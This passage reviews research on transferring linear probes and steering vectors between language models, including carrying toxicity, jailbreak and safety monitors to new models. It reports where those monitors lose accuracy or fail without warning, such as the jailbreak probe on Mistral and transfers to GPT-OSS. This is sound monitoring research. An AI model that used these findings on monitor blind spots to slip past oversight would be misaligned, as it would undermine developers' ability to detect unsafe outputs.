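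Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map connects the activations of different models, because models trained on the same data build their activations from the same underlying features. They transferred steering vectors from small models to large ones and concluded that small models can guide the behaviour of larger ones.

### Do probes travel better than steering vectors?

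Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so we can't tell from their results which of the two transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker tested both on the same pairs, using the three models from their comparison of probing and steering directions. For probes, they divided the carried probe's AUROC above 0.5 by that of the new model's own probe. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.89, the carried probe keeps 0.39/0.46, or 85%. For steering, they compared the carried mean difference with the new model's own, at the same level of side effects. The table shows the percentage kept.

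| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81–91%, and steering kept less in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, the researchers had defined strong sharing as at least 80% and weak sharing as less than 50%. But nine cases were inconclusive by these criteria, usually because steering fell between the two thresholds. Only the transfer from LLaMA to Gemma on truthfulness showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering.

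The two percentages also measure different things. A good probe's AUROC falls more slowly than its separation between the classes, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its separation still has an AUROC of about 0.89. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases instead of 11, including all six for truthfulness. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they aren't independent.

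The controls give clearer evidence for the two transfer rules. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering vectors moved from Gemma by the probe rule kept between −13% and 7% of the steering effect.

The weaker steering could also be due to a poor map. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the new model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

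### Which directions have to align?

A map between whole activations has to match thousands of dimensions, most of which have no effect on a given set of probes. Lee and Kondor, who also derived the polynomial probes, argue that only the directions that affect the probes need to match.

Suppose activations have three entries and a developer has two probes, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The third entry affects neither score, so the activations (2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, −40) both score 2 on the first probe and 5 on the second. Treating activations with the same scores as a single point gives the *probe-visible quotient*, which here has two dimensions.

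Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weights of the probes in the developer's collection, or *bank*. A direction v is invisible to the bank if Wv = 0. Lee and Kondor prove that if the banks of two models produce the same set of score functions on the same inputs, the models' quotients by these invisible directions match through a unique linear map, even if the models have different widths. This is because a point in the quotient is determined by its list of scores, and both models can produce the same lists. The theorem adds little to its assumption, since two models that meet the assumption already encode the same concepts linearly. An approximate version bounds the error by the score mismatch divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of W.

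The quotient takes four steps to compute and use:

1. Train the probes on the source model and stack their weights into W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how strongly they affect the scores. Keep those whose singular value is more than a thousandth of the largest, and let Q be the matrix with these directions as its rows.
3. Run unlabelled texts through both models, and use ridge regression to predict Qh_source from h_target.
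4. Apply the source model's probes to the predictions.

An 11-probe bank on Qwen-2.5-7B gives an 11-dimensional quotient, while the whole activation has 3,584 dimensions. Predicting the quotient instead of the whole activation doesn't improve accuracy for probes in the bank. Ridge regression fits each output separately, so predicting 11 combinations of entries gives the same result as predicting all 3,584 entries with the same penalty and then combining them. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, the quotient and full-state maps had identical AUROCs on concepts in the bank.

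### Moving safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor trained the 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without using labels from those models. The table shows the AUROC for five concepts. The last column is for a network with Qwen's architecture and random weights.

| Concept | Qwen-2.5-7B (source) | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
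| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Breaches of a moderation policy | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

On Mistral, the five probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. Four of them lost at most 0.07 compared with the source model, but the jailbreaking probe lost about 0.3. A developer without labels from Mistral would not have known about that drop.

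The random network shows that the map can't produce these scores from just any activations. It may be an easy control to beat, though, because the probes read the last token, and in an untrained network that token's activation probably contains little information about the rest of the text. A word-count classifier is a harder test. With 500 labels, it reached 0.836 for toxicity and 0.710 for sentiment, well below the carried probes.

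The carried probes can also reduce how often a model answers harmful requests. Lee and Kondor had each model write eight answers to every prompt and used the probes to pick the least risky one, or to refuse if all eight looked too risky. The share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. But the models also wrongly refused 5–6% of benign requests, up from at most 0.5%.

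### The in-span fraction

The quotient makes a difference when someone wants to carry a probe that isn't in the bank. It keeps only the part of the new probe that lies in the bank's visible directions. The *in-span fraction* measures how large that part is:

‖Qw‖² / ‖w‖²

With the two-probe bank above, a new probe (1, 0, 3) keeps only (1, 0, 0), so its in-span fraction is 1/10. Lee and Kondor propose using a low fraction as a warning that the bank doesn't cover a concept.

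In synthetic data, rotating a concept away from the bank's directions lowered the quotient's balanced accuracy smoothly, as expected. It fell from 0.99 when the fraction was 1 to 0.75 at 0.5 and about chance at 0. A full-state map's accuracy stayed at about 0.99 throughout.

They then tested three real concepts that they had left out of an eight-probe bank:

| Concept left out | In-span fraction | Qwen-2.5-3B, quotient | Qwen-2.5-3B, full state | Mistral, quotient | Mistral, full state |
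|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.760 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harmful content | 0.124 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

The full-state map scored higher every time, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95. Lee and Kondor see this as a weakness, because the map gives no sign that the bank doesn't cover these concepts. They define a *silent failure* as a concept with an in-span fraction below 0.05 whose full-state transfer reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. Of the 21 concepts, 5 were silent failures with the 11-probe bank and 8 with a five-probe bank.

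The name is misleading, because these transfers worked. They lacked a certificate, meaning a reason to trust them before anyone had checked them against labels. A certificate would be valuable to a developer who has no labels for the new model. For concepts that pass the threshold, the drop in score would be small. The quotient scored 1 to 3 points lower than the full-state map with the larger bank and 4 to 7 points lower with the smaller one. The developer would also have to give up every monitor that failed the threshold, including the ones that work.

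However, the in-span fraction is a poor certificate. Calculating it for a concept requires the source model's probe for that concept, and developers who have that probe can add it to the bank. Adding it raises the fraction to 1 and makes the quotient's result the same as the full-state map's. A low fraction therefore means that the bank lacks a probe, not that the two models represent the concept differently.

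A high fraction doesn't guarantee success either. The jailbreaking probe was in the bank, so its fraction was 1, yet it did worst on Mistral. When the researchers removed it from the bank, its fraction fell to 0.17. The part the quotient kept then reached an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.669 for the whole probe. Across 18 concepts, low fractions went with larger losses for the quotient (correlations of 0.72 to 0.83), as expected, since the quotient discards whatever lies outside the span. For the full-state map, the correlations were 0.07 to 0.40, and none was clearly different from zero. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the fraction is an imperfect predictor on real data.

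### Does the alignment text cover the concept?

A map can also fail because the texts used to fit it were unrelated to the probe's concept. When Lee and Kondor fitted the map from Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-3B on film reviews alone, the sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.966, but the toxicity probe had 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. With texts from a toxicity dataset, the toxicity probe's AUROC rose to 0.902 and the jailbreaking probe's to 0.941. All these probes were in the bank, so the in-span fraction could not have revealed the problem.

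Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, propose a coverage score for judging whether a direction will carry over to another model. Suppose the alignment texts vary along some direction in the source model by a total squared amount s. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a share s/(s + λ) of that direction. If λ is 1, it keeps 99% when s is 99, half when s is 1, and nothing when s is 0. The coverage score is the length of a direction after this shrinkage divided by its length before, so it requires no labels from the target model. The researchers prove that if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant texts, a score near 1 means that the carried direction is close to the target model's own direction.

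The experiments covered 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered pairs. Learned maps carried refusal directions for steering and mean-difference probes for sentiment from one model to another. "Recovered" means the carried direction's steering effect in the target model, as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction.

| Alignment text | Refusal steering recovered | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
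|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 2% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those the direction is for | 102% | 89.6% |
| None (the target's own direction) | 100% | 89.5% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to 102%. The coverage score tracked these differences. Refusal steering recovered 99% on average when the score was at least 0.95, but only 4% when it was below 0.8. The score depends only on the source model, so it didn't predict which pairs of models would work best with a given map.

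These results suggest that much of the steering loss in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment came from fitting the maps on neutral text. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary questions alone, the sentiment probe kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy while refusal steering kept 54%, a gap similar to Sadeghi and Becker's. Both losses disappeared when they added relevant prompts to the fitting data. Repeating Sadeghi and Becker's comparison with such prompts would test whether steering vectors transfer less well than probes.

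The refusal prompts, though described as unlabelled, are in effect labelled, because someone had to pick 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones. Computing the refusal direction in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. Carrying the direction over from another model therefore saves no labelling, though its success is evidence that the models implement refusal in similar ways. Carrying helped more with a direction for choosing correct answers to science questions. The carried direction recovered 88% of the gain from the target's own direction, while a method that used only unlabelled data from the target did worse than using no direction.

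### A closer fit can make a worse map

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared several kinds of map on 30 pairs of models from four families. Ridge regression and small neural networks predicted the target's activations more accurately than a rotation did, yet mean-difference probes transferred better through the rotation. The likely reason is the shrinkage described above, since some of the information that probes need lies in low-variance directions, which a rotation doesn't shrink. In neutral text, 97% of the variance lay in a quarter of the directions, and ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most.

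Lee and Kondor found the opposite. With their largest set of alignment texts, the average AUROC was 0.864 for ridge regression and 0.744 for a rotation. Their texts came from the same datasets as the concepts, so the relevant directions probably varied enough to avoid most of the shrinkage. If this explanation is right, a rotation is the safer choice when only neutral text is available.

### When is carrying a probe worthwhile?

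If developers still have the labelled texts and the labels depend only on the prompt, refitting the probe takes little compute and, according to Alpman and Altun, is usually preferable. Carrying a probe to a different model is for cases where the texts have been deleted, are private, or belong to another company.

A map would save more work when the label depends on the model's own behaviour, but probes for such labels can be harder to transfer. On three tasks with labels that depended on the prompt, Alpman and Altun's mean-difference probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. When the label was whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user, their AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and that of logistic regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt, which no map between activations can fix. Sadeghi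 and Becker's probes for whether a model can answer a question did better, keeping 89–96%, perhaps because the labels matched more often between their models.

Estimates of how much labelling a carried probe saves vary widely. In Alpman and Altun's four main tasks, a carried probe matched a new probe trained on between 4 and 57 labelled examples from the new model, which a developer could label in a few hours at most. Lee and Kondor's carried toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.912 for a new probe trained on 500 labelled examples.

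## Can different models share a probe without a learned map?

A learned map converts one model's activations into another's. Researchers can do without one if they describe each input in coordinates that both models share from the start. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe an input by how similar its activation is to those of a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. For a probe on a language model, the method has four steps:

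1. Pick k anchor texts, without labels.
2. Run them through each model and store their activations.
3. For every other text, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and each anchor's.
4. Train the probe on these k numbers instead of on the activation.

The list has k entries however wide the model is, so a probe trained on one model can run on any other.

### A case with three anchors

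Suppose the anchors have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and a new text has activation (1, 1). The table shows the angles between the new text and the anchors after several changes to all four activations.

| Change | New text | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 | Angle to anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 45° | 45° | 90° |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 1) | 45° | 45° | 90° |
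| Double both entries | (2, 2) | 45° | 45° | 90° |
| Double the first entry | (2, 1) | 27° | 63° | 127° |
| Add 1 to the first entry | (2, 1) | 27° | 18° | 63° |

Rotating the space or rescaling it uniformly preserves the angles, but stretching one direction or shifting every point changes them. Moschella and colleagues therefore assume that retraining a network changes its activations only in ways that preserve angles. They argue that shifts are a minor problem because networks commonly centre their activations.

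The assumption of preserved angles fits the symmetries of LLaMA's residual stream, but not those of the last layer, which include stretching.

Stretching is a problem because of how an anchored probe moves between models. With cosine similarities, a linear probe's score is

Σ cⱼ (aⱼ·h) / (‖aⱼ‖‖h‖) = w·h / ‖h‖, where w = Σ cⱼaⱼ / ‖aⱼ‖

The probe is linear in the activation scaled to length 1, and its direction w is a weighted sum of anchor activations, much like the probes that Leask and Al Moubayed built from ten stored texts. If a matrix A maps the first model's activations h to the second model's activations Ah, the probe's direction in the second model is roughly Aw. This is the rule for moving steering vectors, but it is correct for probes only if A is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

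Moschella and colleagues' experiments suggest that the angles often match well enough. They compared about 20,000 English words in two sets of word vectors, using 300 anchors. The two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the anchored ones. They also trained classifiers of question types on one transformer and applied them to another. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.76 with anchors and 0.21 without. An anchored classifier scored 0.88 on the transformer it was trained on.

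### Why might the angles agree?

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. They hypothesized that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence came from comparing language models with vision models. More capable models seemed to arrange captions and the matching images more similarly.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this trend came from how researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise with model width even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the best match many times, and took the 95th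 percentile of the results, c, as the new zero. A score T becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), so 0.30 becomes 0.125 if c is 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Linear CKA, a common measure, compares the similarities between all inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only for neighbour overlap.

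In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement between models is large-scale as well as local. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This measure of large-scale agreement also rose with capability after the correction. But the models agreed much less on distances. When a 10% difference in length reduced a shared link's weight by about 61%, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but this one also flattened the trend with capability.

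*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about, and that the apparent convergence may therefore partly be spurious correlation.

Anchored probes depend on the numerical values of the angles, so the evidence on distances counts against sharing them between models. But the angles may match more closely between two language models than between a language model and a vision model, and a probe only needs the combination of angles it uses to match.

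### Do robust vision models converge?

In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed a narrower kind of convergence. They claimed that image classifiers learn similar representations, whatever their architecture, if they undergo adversarial training, which teaches them to resist small changes to an image that would otherwise fool them.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this with four similarity measures. On ImageNet1k, the large image dataset Jones and colleagues had used, more robust networks had more similar representations. On a smaller version of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, only the measure based on nearest neighbours rose significantly with robustness.

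The networks' predictions on ordinary images also agreed less as robustness increased, even on ImageNet1k. By three of the four measures, two networks' activations were more similar on images they classified differently than on images they classified the same way. The disagreement seems to come from the final classification layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's final layer with a linear classifier trained on that network's activations, the predictions agreed more, although accuracy fell. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two networks will classify an input the same way, or that a classifier from one will work on the other.

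### Anchored probes in language models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested probe transfer directly. Their main version joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector and measures its angles to the anchors, so there is no need to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 131,072 numbers into 300 angles. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so a different rotation at every layer would not change the angles. However, a layer whose activations are ten times as long as another's contributes about 100 times as much to that sum.

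They trained a linear probe on one model, froze it along with the averages and scales used to standardize its inputs, and applied it to another. The second model only had to process the anchors, which needed no labels from it. The probes predicted three things:

- *Factual correctness*: which option in a multiple-choice question is right, read just before the model answers.
- *Safety*: whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's response unsafe.
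- *Mathematical correctness*: whether a solution will turn out to be right, read after 128 tokens.

The first two tasks used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The third used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Bakker and Louizos used each model in turn as the target and chose the probe that transferred best among the other models, so they used no labels from the target to choose it. The table shows AUROCs, and the last column is the share of the anchored probe's above-chance AUROC that remained after transfer.

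| Task | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe from another model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Safety | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Mathematical correctness | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Replacing activations with angles lowered accuracy only slightly, and on mathematics a probe from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model. Choosing the source model helped somewhat. Averaged over all sources, the AUROCs were 0.887, 0.814 and 0.752.

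As a control, Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. The ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480 on the multiple-choice tasks, compared with 0.940 for anchored probes, and 0.497 on safety. So these two models don't share coordinates despite having the same dimensions, and the anchors make their activations more comparable. The control doesn't show that anchors work better than a fitted map. Researchers could compare the two methods on the same texts, because running the anchors through both models also produces the paired activations needed to fit a map.

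### What do the factual probes detect?

The results on factual correctness may be less impressive than they look. Just before a model answers, its activations reveal which option it is about to choose, and anchored probes for that choice kept 99.1% of their above-chance AUROC across models. If a model is usually right, a probe that detects its choice will also appear to detect the truth. The two-choice tests fit this explanation:

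| Test | Models' average accuracy | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 95.8% | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.4% | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 68.8% | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Transfer was worst on TruthfulQA, where the models' answers were least reliable. Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, was the weakest target. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how well probes transferred to it was 0.976.

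A test on Llama models of different sizes suggests the same thing. A probe trained on the 1B model had an AUROC of 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70B model, almost as good as the 70B model's own probe (0.960). The 70B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.505 on the 1B model, which is about chance. A probe that detects a model's preferred answer would produce this pattern, because the larger model's preferences are more often right. Bakker and Louizos suggest instead that larger models keep the features that small ones use and add distinctions that small ones lack. Comparing the transferred probe with the probability each model gives its own answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

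The probe can still be useful, but this limits what a developer can use it for. A monitor for factual errors is most valuable when the model is about to give a wrong answer, and a probe that tracks which answer the model chooses would miss those cases.

### New data and updated models

Bakker and Louizos also applied the probes to related datasets, both on the same model and on different ones. They kept the anchors from the original data.

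| Change of data | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between multiple-choice tests | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Between two safety datasets | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.724 |
| From competition to school mathematics | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

On mathematics, an anchored probe transferred to a new model and a new dataset beat an ordinary probe transferred only to a new dataset. This may be partly because the anchored probe fits 300 weights instead of thousands, which leaves less room for overfitting. Training the ordinary probe on 300 principal components of the activations would test this.

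The safety average combines two transfer directions with very different results. Across models, the AUROC was 0.796 when transferring from Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, to the curated prompts of BeaverTails, but only 0.651 in the other direction. Toxic-chat texts were slightly farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails texts were from the Toxic-chat anchors. Mixing anchors from both datasets didn't reliably help.

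For model updates, they followed Duan's setup and trained probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the frozen probes' average loss in AUROC points, as a range over four kinds of update.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers together |
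|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The six-layer anchored probe held up best in every case. But on the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary ones, so the anchors alone can't explain the improvement. Testing an ordinary probe on all six layers would show whether combining layers is enough. The ordinary probes' losses also qualify the earlier evidence that XSTest probes survive fine-tuning, since Duan rarely saw drops this large with the same prompts.

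### Where transfer fails

Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was outside both groups of models. Transferred probes predicted mathematical correctness with an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. An anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present, but the transferred probes didn't detect it. Bakker and Louizos mention the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its parts, as a possible cause. GPT-OSS also reasons before writing its solution, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text. Probes for factual correctness did transfer to the same model, reaching 0.944, so its architecture doesn't block transfer in general.

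Safety probes also did worse on some new model families. On Toxic-chat, carried probes had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures were 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575, but these are very uncertain because only 1–5% of the responses were unsafe, or an average of two to ten in a test set of 200. Even within the original group, a BeaverTails probe from Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B.

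A developer can't yet predict these failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos measured how closely the distances between anchors agreed in pairs of models. The correlation between this agreement and the AUROC after transfer was 0.146, with a 95% interval that included zero. This also weakens the link to the Platonic hypothesis, because if probes transferred due to a shared overall geometry, pairs with more similar geometry should have done clearly better.

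Losses are larger when a monitor can afford few false alarms. With a cut-off that flags 10% of safe responses, anchored probes caught this share of unsafe ones:

| Dataset | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 65.9% | 53.0% |

Even a 10% false-alarm rate is too high for most monitors, because unsafe responses are rare. Setting the cut-off on a new model also requires examples the developer knows are safe.

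Transferring a probe between models would have saved little work in these three tasks, because new labels would have been easy to get. The correct multiple-choice answers don't depend on the model, Llama Guard labels responses automatically, and a program can grade the mathematics.
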